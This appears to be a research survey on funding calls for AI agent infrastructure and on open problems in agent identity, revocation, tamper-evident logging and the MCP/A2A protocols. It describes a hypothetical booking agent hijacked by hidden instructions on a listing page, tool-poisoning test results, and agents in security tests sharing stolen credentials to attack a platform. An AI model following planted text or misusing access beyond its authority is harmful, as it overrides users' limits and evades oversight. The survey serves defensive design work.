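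ARIA has more money specifically for agents. The *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), dated 10 February, describes a £49.8 million programme to help agents deal with each other securely in untrusted environments. Grants range from £100,000 to £3 million and last 3 to 18 months. The tooling track funds open-source agents and components, and the fundamental research track funds work towards provable security guarantees. The third track, the Arena, is a competition in which agents try to complete tasks without breaking their users' security rules while other teams try to make them break those rules. ARIA has set aside an initial £8 million for its prizes.

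Much of this overlaps with agent infrastructure. The tooling track mentions languages for agents' contracts that would cover verification, disputes and logging, and auditing tools that turn a record of what an agent did into a short, convincing statement. But ARIA expected to concentrate on negotiation and on software that designs security protocols, so audit tools were not its main interest. ARIA had also funded a short early project called "Who am I? Digital identity in embodied AI".

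ARIA judges projects on six criteria: contribution to the programme, difference from existing work, how well defined the project is, how responsible it is, the team's motivation and benefit to the UK. To assess difference, it considers whether the approach is innovative and distinct from technologies that others already fund or develop. Unlike the funders of the joint call, ARIA welcomes companies of any size as lead applicants and asks every applicant for a commercial hypothesis. It also plans a separate call for production software, pilots and other adoption work, expected in mid-2027. Funded software must carry open-source licences. The first round closed on 24 March 2026, and ARIA now accepts applications on a rolling basis and reviews them quarterly, according to its *Scaling Trust*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed 31 October as the next cut-off.

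The Foresight Institute, a US non-profit, offers much smaller grants, typically $30,000 to $100,000. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* on coordination and accountability, which also closed on 31 October 2026, covered distributed oversight, agent monitoring, verification, open coordination protocols, incident reporting and AI insurance. The criteria include reducing existential risk and making progress within one to three years, in case very capable AI arrives soon. Foresight requires open-source results and strongly prefers applicants who will spend time at its Nodes, where grantees work in person.

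### Labels and screens compared

| Call | Money | What the funder calls the work | Screen most likely to stop an infrastructure project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, December 2024 | Up to $500,000 each | Agent governance infrastructure | One-year limit; direct application to frontier models |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, June 2026 | Up to $10m in total; up to $1m each | Multi-agent safety | Market failure; new problems specific to agents; several independent parties |
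| Coefficient Giving, governance, closed January 2026 | Typically $200,000 to $2m a year | Technical AI governance, if it fits | Major relevance to catastrophic risk |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety, 2025 | About $40m in total | Not named; control evaluations are nearest | Priority for 21 listed areas |
| NSF, February 2026 | Share of an estimated $40m programme | Secure open-source ecosystems | A viable open-source ecosystem |
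| ARIA, from February 2026 | £49.8m programme; £100,000 to £3m each | Secure coordination between agents | Difference from existing work; benefit to the UK |
| Foresight Institute, closed October 2026 | Typically $30,000 to $100,000 each | Coordination and decentralised alignment | Existential risk; short timelines; work at its Nodes |

Foresight is the only funder in the table that puts infrastructure under a heading containing "alignment", a word it applies to groups of agents as well as individual models. The funders' selection criteria matter more than their labels. Coefficient Giving and Foresight favor work on the worst harms, and the joint call favors work that companies won't do. Projects using known methods can more easily meet the NSF letter's criteria, provided the result is open and others can build on it.

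### One proposal under different rules

Suppose a university group in Chicago wants $400,000 over 18 months to find a way to revoke an agent's ID after several companies have copied the agent. The group will test its scheme on A2A and release the code.

The joint call covers almost exactly this problem, and the budget fits Tier 2. The AI Safety Fund also wanted work on agent identity, but would have refused the proposal because the project is six months too long. ARIA could allow 18 months under its research track (its tooling projects last a year at most), but the group would have to move most of the work to the UK or show that it would benefit the UK in some other way. Foresight would normally cover no more than a quarter of the budget. At about $267,000 a year, the project is within Coefficient Giving's usual range, though the group would need to connect it to catastrophic risk. The total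 budget exceeds the NSF's $300,000 cap on smaller awards, so the group would have to compete for a larger one.

The same project would be ineligible for the joint call if a start-up led it, whatever its scientific merit. ARIA would accept the application, and Foresight would ask why a company needed a grant.

Changing the method has a similar effect. Suppose the group gives agents the same certificates that websites use and changes nothing else. Under the joint call, this would count as naive application, and ARIA might find it too similar to existing technology. The NSF could still be interested if the group were building an open system that many organisations would use. If the group instead trained agents to stop working when told their IDs had been revoked, the joint call would exclude the project as single-agent safety. The project might, however, suit Schmidt Sciences' agenda on trustworthy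 AI.

The group hopes to prevent much the same harm in each version. A reviewer who hears that an infrastructure project was ineligible for a safety fund should therefore ask which rule excluded it before counting the ineligibility against it.

### How decisions can differ from the criteria

None of these calls publishes numerical weights for its criteria. The joint call and Coefficient Giving evaluate proposals "holistically", and ARIA expects proposals to be strong on some criteria and weak on others. ARIA also chooses projects as a portfolio, so a good proposal on identity could be rejected because another team had already covered the topic. In the joint call, a partner may attach its own conditions to a project it agrees to fund.

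Open calls also account for only part of the money. According to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a listing by the AI safety fellowship programme MATS, Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, compared with the roughly $40 million planned for that year's call. The team seeks out potential grantees, pitches neglected projects to them, and writes assessments of importance, neglectedness and tractability. An outsider would learn far more from such an assessment of agent IDs than from their absence from a list of 21 areas. Coefficient Giving has also moved governance staff from its open call to finding gaps itself, so the published examples may become a poorer guide to what it funds.

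A refusal may not be final, because the AI Safety Fund, Coefficient Giving and Foresight can pass promising applications to other donors if the applicant agrees. But ARIA and Foresight give unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, and Coefficient Giving usually gives none on initial applications. An applicant whose agent-ID project is turned down may never learn whether the reviewers thought it belonged to another field, doubted that it was new, or preferred another project.

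## How much of agent identity is still open research

Engineers mostly know how to give credentials to agents that work inside one company. The open problems arise when agents from different companies interact, when somebody copies or alters an agent, and when an attacker tricks an agent whose credentials are valid.

Specialists disagree about how far existing identity methods can be extended to agents. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* attributes many current failures to old habits, such as sharing passwords or issuing keys that never expire, and recommends building on established standards. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems for agents cannot be derived from those made for people. At a conference session covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said the field was divided between evolving today's standards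 and replacing them, with more people favouring evolution. He also said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of project.

### From sign-in to revocation

In the Lisbon booking, existing tools would handle an agent's credentials roughly like this:

1. The user signs in. Under OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, an identity provider issues an ID token, which is a signed record that this user logged in at this time.
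2. The user authorises the agent. Under OAuth, an authorisation server issues an access token that specifies which service the agent may use, what it may do there and when the token expires. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add details, such as "€500, these four nights, refundable only".
3. The agent's software gets an identity of its own. Under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, a trusted service checks facts about the process, such as which machine it runs on, and then issues a short-lived certificate.
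4. The agent presents its token with each request. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, like cash. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a private key that the agent must use to sign each request, so a thief who copies only the token cannot spend it.
5. The hotel's software checks the signature, the expiry time and the permitted actions. It can often do this without contacting the issuer, which is fast.
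6. To revoke the agent's authority, the issuer marks the token as invalid and stops renewing it. A service that asks the issuer about every request finds out immediately. A service that checks tokens by itself goes on accepting this one until it expires.

Most of the technology for agent identity predates AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production and call authentication the most mature part of the field. But they also cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for programs. Companies that rely on shared keys need engineering work more than new research. The OpenID Foundation (2026) likewise told NIST in March that people expect finer control over agents than the identity systems in use can provide.

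An agent also has several identities at once, and a credential for one does not establish the others. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| Level | Existing record or credential | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model card, or a digital fingerprint of the weights | A card does not prove that the running model matches it |
| Configured agent (instructions, persona, tools) | Agent card, or a fingerprint of the instructions | That nobody has misled the agent since it started |
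| Running process | SPIFFE certificate | What the process will do next |
| Authority to act | OAuth token | Who authorised whom along a chain of agents |

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes joining these levels by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect. The agent would carry the user's ID token, an agent-ID token with facts about the agent, and a delegation token in which the user authorises that agent to do certain things for a limited time. The delegation token would refer to the other two, so the hotel could check who authorised which agent to do what.

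The three-token scheme mostly combines existing parts, so a competent team could probably build it. The same paper's other proposal is less certain to work. South and colleagues want users to state limits in plain language, which software would translate into formal access rules that people can audit. The software would have to turn "somewhere quiet and not too expensive" into a price cap and a list of districts, and if the translation is wrong, every later check will enforce the wrong rule.

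### Passing authority down a chain

When one agent hands a hotel booking to a second, the second should receive no more authority than it needs, and a third agent should receive no more than the second had. Otsuka and colleagues say the central accountability gap is the lack of a standard for checking these chains of delegation. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked the public about delegation, revocation and ties between agents and people in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026).

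The obstacle is a lack of common standards, not cryptography. In 2014, Google researchers published a design for tokens called macaroons. A holder can add restrictions to a macaroon before passing it on but cannot remove any. A draft specification called Transaction Tokens is designed to carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents. But the companies in a chain also need to accept the same credential formats and trust the same issuers. Otsuka and colleagues found that current products do neither, which is a problem for standards bodies to solve.

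A research problem remains even if they agree. Suppose the first agent may "book accommodation under €500", and the second company's software supports only two permissions, "create reservation" and "charge card". A program can verify that €300 is less than €500, but it can't easily verify that "charge card" is narrower than "book accommodation", because that depends on what the card pays for. Two companies can settle this in advance for hotel bookings, but nobody has a general method for agents that receive new kinds of task every day.

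### Fifty copies and one budget

Suppose a user gives an agent permission to spend $200, and the operator starts 50 copies to get the work done faster. If each shop checks only that the credential is valid and the purchase is within the limit, the copies can spend a total of $10,000.

Separate IDs do not prevent this. If each instance has its own ID, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed, an investigator could later tell which instance bought what. But all 50 IDs link to the same permission, and the $200 limit has to apply to the instances' combined spending.

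The known fix is a shared budget record. Before each purchase, the shop or the agent's operator reserves the money in the record, and the reservation fails if it would take the total above $200. The record has to check the balance and deduct the amount in a single step. Otherwise two copies of the agent could both see $200 available and both spend it.

This requires at least one extra message per purchase. If purchases average $2, the budget covers 100 purchases, which need 100 checks. The operator could instead let each copy draw $20 at a time, which cuts the number of checks to ten. But then only ten copies can hold money at once, and a copy with $5 left can't buy a $6 item without checking the record again. Giving every copy $4 at the start would need no further checks, but no copy could make a $30 purchase even if the other 49 had spent nothing. Whoever keeps the record also learns about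 every withdrawal, and when the record is offline, the operator has to either stop purchases or let them continue without enforcing the limit.

People who build databases or payment systems already know all of this. Card issuers, for example, check purchases against one account, wherever the card is used. Limits that no bank enforces, such as "contact at most 20 people" or "delete at most one file", are harder. Copies of an agent might contact people through five different services, none of which has a reason to keep a joint count. A shared counter is easy to design, so the remaining problem is getting all five services to adopt it.

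If a thief copies an agent together with its private key, a shop can't tell the copy from the original. Hardware that never releases the key can prevent this, and Otsuka and colleagues think that nothing else can guarantee that an instance is unique. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, about 700 OpenAI agents helped attack the AI platform Hugging Face during security tests, after finding working credentials and sharing access information with each other. Tying those credentials to particular machines might have made them useless to the agents, but the agents also exploited software vulnerabilities, which better credentials would not have fixed.

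### Agents that change or merge

An agent's permissions can stay the same even when the operator changes its model, instructions and tools overnight. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, calls this "identity drift".

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to a signature of its current code and model. The system would recheck the match at each critical operation. If somebody had swapped the model, the check would fail and the agent would have to apply for a new identity.

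A fingerprint can show that an agent's instructions have changed, but not whether the change matters. Correcting a typo would alter the fingerprint, and so would adding a line that tells the agent to ignore spending limits. Memory is harder to handle because it changes with every task. If the fingerprint includes memory, the agent's ID constantly expires, and if it leaves memory out, an attacker can alter the agent's behaviour through its memory without triggering the check. An operator who rents a model from another company also can't fingerprint the weights and has to rely on the provider's statement about which model is running. Deciding which changes should cancel an agent's permissions is still an unsolved problem, even though detecting changes to ordinary code is a solved one.

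Merging two agents raises the question of which permissions the combined agent should have, a question that has rarely come up with passports or software licences. Suppose a clinic has one agent that can read patient records but not contact outsiders, and another that can email outsiders but not read the records. If the merged agent keeps both sets of permissions, it can email the records to anyone. If it keeps only the permissions the two agents shared, it can do neither job.

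The cautious fix is to revoke both IDs and have the people responsible grant new permissions from scratch. That is easy enough, but the merged agent's memory may still contain records that the first agent read. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how to restrict the flow of information through programs. Those methods are difficult to apply inside a language model, where anything the model has read can influence anything it writes.

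### No body to recognise

Human identity systems ultimately rely on the body, because a person who loses every document still has the same face and fingerprints. An agent has no equivalent. Its operator can delete it and start another in seconds, which makes it easy to escape a ban or a bad reputation.

The usual approach is to tie an agent's ID to something that lasts longer than the agent, such as a piece of hardware, a company or a person. This works well when one company runs both the agents and the machines, but less well when an agent runs on someone's laptop, where it often uses the owner's account and can do whatever the owner can. If a user gives an agent a password, an online shop may be unable to tell the agent from the user. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at credentials that bind agents to their users, but describes the work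 as in its early phases.

Binding an agent to a person also has legal limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that someone technically authorised an agent, but not whether that person had the legal power to do so. For example, an employee might let an agent sign contracts that the employee has no right to sign. The agent's credentials would pass every check, but a court might still have to decide whether the company was bound. The paper proposes a legal registry of agents with machine-readable legal terms that are evaluated as the agent acts, but engineers can't establish whether courts would accept those terms.

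### Three thousand actions after the decision to stop

The security industry chose many of its credential lifetimes with people in mind, and these may leave too long a delay before an agent loses access. If a 300-second credential is renewed just before the user decides to revoke it, an agent that acts ten times a second can take 3,000 more actions before the credential expires, compared with 30 for a person who clicks once every ten seconds.

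Faster revocation is possible, at a price. Suppose an issuer serves 10,000 such agents:

| Method | Actions possible after the decision to revoke | Load on the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| 300-second credentials | Up to 3,000 | About 33 renewals a second |
| 30-second credentials | Up to 300 | About 333 renewals a second |
| Live check of every action | Only those already under way | 100,000 checks a second |
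| 300-second credentials, with live checks for the riskiest 1% of actions | Up to 3,000, but almost none of the riskiest | About 33 renewals and 1,000 checks a second |

Live checks also slow the agent down. If an agent takes ten actions a second, a 20-millisecond check would use a fifth of the time available for each one. Somebody also has to decide what happens when the checking service fails. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the access-control company Permit.io, describes a choice between halting critical work and carrying on at some risk. Checking only the riskiest actions seems the best compromise for most companies, provided they can identify those actions in advance.

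Within one company these are ordinary engineering choices. Guaranteeing a maximum delay across companies with no central authority is still a research problem.

Revocation also accounts for only part of the delay. If nobody notices for an hour that the agent has gone wrong, it will already have taken 36,000 actions. Instant revocation would then prevent only the last 3,000 of 39,000 actions, or about 8%. Anyone who proposes faster revocation should therefore explain how people will notice the problem soon enough for it to help.

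Human approval does not scale to these speeds. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which users who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this by flooding people with login prompts until they approve one. A user could instead approve a whole plan in advance, which some AI developers are working on, but then something has to detect when the agent departs from it. A reader commented under NIST's post that each authorisation can be valid while the agent's work as a whole no longer matches what the user authorised.

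### Valid credentials and bad instructions

The second agent in the Lisbon case was what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that somebody tricks into misusing authority it legitimately has. Better authentication does not help, because the agent's identity is genuine.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that an agent working for one person carry both its own identity and that person's, and be able to do only what both are permitted to do. He also recommends a proxy that attaches credentials to the agent's requests, so that the agent never holds a password it could leak. But a hijacked agent can still misuse its legitimate access, and a proxy that attaches credentials to any request will help it do so.

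NIST addressed the same problem on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), which sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what they require together:

- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for, which investigators can trace back to whoever launched it.
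- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent is permitted to do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- The system records what the agent does in a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter.

Keeping an agent's permissions separate from its decisions matters most when the agent is a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its authority. A payment card with a €500 limit, for example, declines anything above that amount, whatever a web page has persuaded the model to book. NIST says that stopping such an attack takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions.

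NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Temporary and minimal access is probably closest to existing practice, while tracing an agent back through several companies is much further away. The project has also left out some of the hardest cases. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary of the original plan, it did not aim to manage external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. The second agent in the Lisbon case could be an untrusted external agent from the hotel's point of view.

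Even a system that met all ten tenets would let some attacks through. Suppose the planted text had told the agent to book a refundable room for €480 at a worse hotel owned by the attacker. The booking would be within every limit the user set. To block it, the system would need to know that the user wanted a good hotel and that this one was a poor choice. Otsuka and colleagues list intent verification among the gaps that no current technology closes. It is the part of agent identity closest to alignment research.

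### Accountability without a public name

A hotel wants to be able to find someone to hold responsible if an agent causes damage. But the user may not want every hotel, shop and platform to know who they are, particularly if companies could use one permanent ID to combine their records. Most commercial products settle this by tying every agent to an identifiable person or organisation.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement in China's national identity system for agents. A user verifies their identity once and then registers a public key for each agent. The Ministry of Public Security holds the verified identity, and another government body, the State Information Center, holds the link between the agent and a pseudonym. Businesses that deal with the agent see neither. Neither agency can identify the person alone, so a legal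 authority has to compel both. The pseudonym is different for each service, so the State Information Center can't use it to track a person across services.

A service that requires accountability verifies a signed credential with every call, so revocation takes effect at the next verified call. Other services may accept calls without a credential. He and colleagues call the set of recorded actions the "accountability surface". A larger surface makes it easier to trace a harmful act, but also lets a service link more of the same agent's actions over time.

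The anonymity depends on institutions, not mathematics. He and colleagues say that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. They argue that the split at least makes such an order visible, because it leaves a record in two places. Those records protect users only if someone independent can inspect them and object. The system also can't guarantee that the registered person is the one responsible, since a criminal could register an agent under someone else's name.

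The paper by He and colleagues is useful evidence that such a system can be built, but weaker evidence that it works. It reports no measurements because it predates the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026. Its lead author works for a technology company and the others work for public bodies, including the State Information Center, which owns a majority of the joint venture that operates the agent-linking service.

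Other designs place trust in different parties. The EU's digital identity wallet lets users hold their own credentials and choose what to disclose. Threshold cryptography splits the ability to identify someone among several parties so that, for example, any three of five must cooperate to do it. This split offers less protection if one government can compel all five. He and colleagues suggest choosing a design according to whether users have more to fear from companies or from the state, which is a political judgement.

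The cryptography for anonymous but traceable credentials is decades old, and He and colleagues don't claim to advance it. The harder problem is combining anonymity with the other things agents need. For example, a shared budget record has to link the spending of 50 copies to the same permission, and anonymous credentials are meant to hide such links. A partial solution is the digital cash that Chaum, Fiat and Naor designed in 1988, which reveals its owner only if the owner spends the same coin twice. But this catches overspending only after it happens, which may be too late if the copies have already done something irreversible.

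### Applied, partly open and open

- Applied: short-lived credentials for agents within one company, tokens tied to private keys, separate identities for agents and users, delegation to a single agent, and shared spending limits where one payment provider handles every purchase.
- Partly open: delegation across several companies, fast revocation without a central authority, deciding which changes to an agent should cancel its ID, distinguishing agents from people in consumer services, and anonymous IDs that a court can trace.
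- Open: checking that a permitted action is what the user meant, comparing permissions for unfamiliar tasks, controlling what a merged agent may do with what it remembers, and enforcing joint limits on copies that remain anonymous.

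## How much of logging and protocol design is still open research

Engineers have known for decades how to keep a record that nobody can secretly alter and how to pass messages between programs. They don't yet have a reliable way to establish why an agent acted as it did, especially when the cause lies in another company's systems. They also can't reliably stop an agent from obeying text it was only meant to read. Much of the remaining work on logs and protocols is agreeing on formats, which can take years but is not research.

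### What a record has to contain

To find out what went wrong in the Lisbon booking, an investigator would need to know which agent acted, for whom, under what authority, on what input and with what effect. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes a format with fields for all five. It is one author's working draft, submitted to the IETF in April 2026, and not a standard. For the second agent's booking, the main fields would be:

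| Question | In the Lisbon booking | Fields in the draft | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | The second agent, its model version and the company running it | Agent ID, agent version, operator ID | Yes |
| For whom? | The user, through the first agent | Principal ID | No |
| Under what authority? | "€500, these four nights, refundable only" | Authorisation context, delegation chain | No |
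| On what input? | The first agent's request and the listing page | Hash of the input, plus hashes of what each tool received and returned | Yes, but only as hashes |
| With what effect? | A non-refundable suite for €2,400 | Outcome state, hash of the output | Yes |

A hash is a fingerprint of some data. The type used here is always 32 bytes long, and changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different hash.

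The fields for the user and the user's authority are optional. Emirdag defines three levels of identity, and the lowest needs only an agent, an operator and a valid signature. A company could therefore follow the format and still leave out the €500 limit, which is probably the most useful fact in a dispute over a €2,400 room.

Storing only a hash of the input protects the user's privacy and saves space, but nobody can turn a hash back into a web page. If the attacker later removes the hidden instructions, an investigator needs a saved copy of the page to see them, and can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine.

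The draft also limits logging to "material" actions, such as moving money, changing a contract or committing another system to something that is hard to undo. Each action produces a single record listing the tools the agent called. The booking would count as material, and its record would include the agent's visit to the listing page as a tool call. But if the agent had read the page a week earlier and kept a note in its memory, the record might contain no reference to the page.

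### How a hash tree reveals tampering

Suppose the company running the second agent changes its log after the user complains. A hash tree makes the change detectable. In a log with four entries, the software hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get g, and c and d together to get h. It then hashes g and h together to get a single value called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

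To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the company supplies the entry and the hashes c and g. The investigator hashes the entry to get d, combines d with c to get h, combines h with g, and compares the result with the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify this method in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* for public logs of website security certificates, and note that it would work for any kind of data.

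Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 entries (2^20), the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. An agent that logs ten actions a second would fill such a log in about 29 hours. A log about a thousand times longer needs only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

Emirdag's draft links records in a simple chain, in which each record's hash depends on the previous record's hash. A chain also reveals tampering, but to check that an early record leads to the latest hash, the investigator has to recompute every link in between. For 1,048,576 records, this would take about 42 megabytes, at about 40 bytes per record. The draft also has the operator register each record with an independent custodian, whose signed receipt can include a short proof like the one above.

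Another practical drawback of chains is that the software cannot produce a record until it has signed the previous one, which creates a bottleneck for an agent running as 50 copies. Giving each copy its own chain would remove the bottleneck, but an auditor would then need to know how many copies there were.

Neither structure helps unless someone outside the company holds an earlier root. Otherwise the company could alter an entry, recompute all the hashes and present the new root as the original. If the company publishes a root every hour, it can secretly rewrite only entries logged since the last one. When it publishes the next root, it can prove that the new log begins with the old one, unchanged. By the formula in Laurie and colleagues' specification, this proof needs at most 21 hashes for a log of 1,048,576 entries.

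A dishonest log-keeper could still show one version of the log to the user's lawyer and another to a regulator. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this, so people who use a log have to trust whoever runs it. Emirdag is more confident and writes that the architecture underneath the draft guarantees a single version. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe that architecture, SCITT, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which the IETF published on its standards track in June 2026. They define a single version as one where every proof comes from the same sequence of statements. To check this in practice, auditors have to compare the roots they have received. Engineers know how to do this, but someone has to be responsible for doing it.

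### What an intact log cannot prove

A valid proof shows that an entry is in the log and that nobody has changed it since the log-keeper committed to that root. It does not show whether the log is complete, whether the entries are true, or why the agent acted.

Emirdag's format numbers the records, so a jump from 56 to 58 would reveal a deletion, but an action the operator never recorded would leave no gap. One remedy is to compare logs from both sides of a transaction, since a hotel, for example, has its own record of a booking. The hotel could also refuse any booking that comes without a log receipt. Laurie and colleagues wanted browsers to apply a similar rule to website certificates, and several major browsers now refuse any certificate missing from the public logs, which gives issuers a strong reason to log them all. Under the hotel's rule, the agent would have to log its request before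 making the booking, whereas a record in Emirdag's format carries the time the action was completed.

Establishing that the entries are true is even harder. The operator signs its own records, and a signature on a false statement is still valid. Emirdag's definition of evidence explicitly excludes whether the recorded action was correct or legal. The IETF's *SCITT Object Binding* (2026), a draft about linking signed statements, warns that a valid set of links does not prove that anyone told the truth. A separate program between the agent and the hotel can keep a record that the agent cannot falsify, but the company that runs the program can still falsify it.

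Emirdag includes an optional hash of the agent's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The trace can be useful evidence of the agent's reasons, but a model may leave out what really influenced it, and the hash proves only which text the model wrote. If the second agent wrote that the suite offered the best value, the log would preserve that sentence whether or not the hidden instructions had caused it.

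### Logging rules and formats in 2026

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces against a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system checked, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, as the appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* points out, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

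The EU AI Act also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by certain other EU laws, they apply from 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), problems with technical standards helped cause the delay. Annex III systems that reach the market before December 2027 will mostly be exempt unless substantially modified later, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A hotel-booking agent is probably not high-risk, so the duties may never apply to a case like the Lisbon booking.

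*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how two forthcoming standards divide the work. The international bodies ISO and IEC are writing the technical specification, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June 2026. The European standards body CEN is writing a companion, prEN 18229-1, that connects logging to the AI Act. If the EU formally adopts the companion as a reference, it will presume that companies following it meet the Act's corresponding requirements. The draft companion, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment on 28 May 2026. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which would leave companies six months to apply it before the first deadline.

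The ISO standard's contents look quite conventional. In an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. Each organisation decides which events to log based on risk, though the draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Organisations must make related events traceable to each other, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

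CEN defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct from the logs enough of how a system was functioning to verify that it matched the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. The company running the second agent could arguably do this for the Lisbon booking by showing that the right version was running and that the agent booked a hotel, which was its intended purpose. The definition concerns one system's conformity, so a company can meet it without finding out that the agent followed instructions from a stranger's web page.

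Many software companies already record their programs' activity with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard. It gives each request a trace ID, which every service passes on to the next, so engineers can reconstruct the request's path. Its conventions for generative AI also set common names for details such as the model used and the tools called. But telemetry is designed mainly for debugging. Companies often keep only a sample of it, and whoever runs the system can usually edit or delete it. Emirdag's record has an optional field for the OpenTelemetry trace ID, which an investigator could use to get from the tamper-evident record to the debugging data.

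Another draft on the IETF's SCITT architecture proposes "action receipts" for agents, which record what an agent did, for whom, under which policy and with what verdict. The draft overlaps heavily with Emirdag's proposal. A committee could choose between the two or merge them without new research.

### One booking over two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets agents find each other and hand over tasks, as Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, explain. The Lisbon booking could use both. With the November 2025 version of MCP, the exchange would go roughly like this:

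1. The first agent's software downloads the second agent's Agent Card from the other company's website. The card is a structured file that lists what the agent can do ("book hotels"), where to send requests and how to sign in.
2. The first agent's software signs in and sends an A2A message asking for four nights in Lisbon, at most €500, refundable only.
3. The second agent's software replies with a task ID and a status, "working".
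4. To reach the hotel listings, the second agent's software connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. Each side states its protocol version and the features it supports, and the agent's side confirms that it is ready.
5. The agent's software asks which tools are available. The server returns a list, with a plain-language description of each tool and the inputs it needs.
6. The model reads the descriptions and chooses the tool for opening a listing. The software sends the request, and the server returns the text of the page, including the hidden instructions.
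7. The model, now following those instructions, calls the booking tool. The server returns a confirmation for the suite.
8. The second agent's software marks the A2A task as completed and attaches the confirmation.

A competent standards engineer would find little new here. The messages are structured text sent over ordinary connections, and all of them in this example follow the rules. The booking goes wrong at step 6, when the model treats part of a web page as an instruction.

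### What each side checks

In A2A, the first agent's software checks the website's security certificate to confirm that it has reached the right domain. The company behind the second agent can also sign its Agent Card, so that others can detect a forged or altered one. But a signature does not show that the agent can book hotels, let alone book them well. The second company, in turn, checks the credentials sent with each request.

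MCP's authorisation rules are optional. An MCP server on the web can require an access token, and if it follows the rules, it must reject tokens issued for a different service. A server running on the user's own computer usually takes its credentials from the computer's settings. The names that the client and server send when they connect are self-reported.

Neither protocol checks whether a tool's description is honest, whether the returned text contains instructions, or whether the booking respects the user's limits. The €500 limit is sent as part of an ordinary message, and neither core protocol requires the hotel's software to enforce it. Engineers could add a signed limit now if hotels agreed to check it.

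An agent can also visit a website without using either protocol. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, an IETF group working on cryptographic authentication for automated visitors. This would help a hotel recognise the agent but would not help the agent detect a malicious listing.

Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that A2A handovers pass real authority between companies without accountability that outsiders can verify cryptographically. They base this criticism on the protocol's design rather than on measured attacks. The measurements for MCP are better.

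### What the security studies measured

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers with automated tools and found ordinary security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. A scanner designed for MCP also flagged 5.5% for tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. Scanners can raise false alarms and miss real problems, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many servers are dangerous. They also don't account for how many people use each server.

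*MCPTox* (Wang et al., 2025) tested how often poisoned descriptions work. It ran 1,312 malicious test cases, built from 45 real servers with 353 tools, against 20 agent set-ups. The most vulnerable set-up, which used OpenAI's o1-mini, did what the attacker wanted in 72.8% of cases. More capable models were often easier to exploit because they were better at following instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of explicit refusal, at less than 3%. An attack can also fail without a refusal, if the agent ignores the planted instructions or fails to carry them out.

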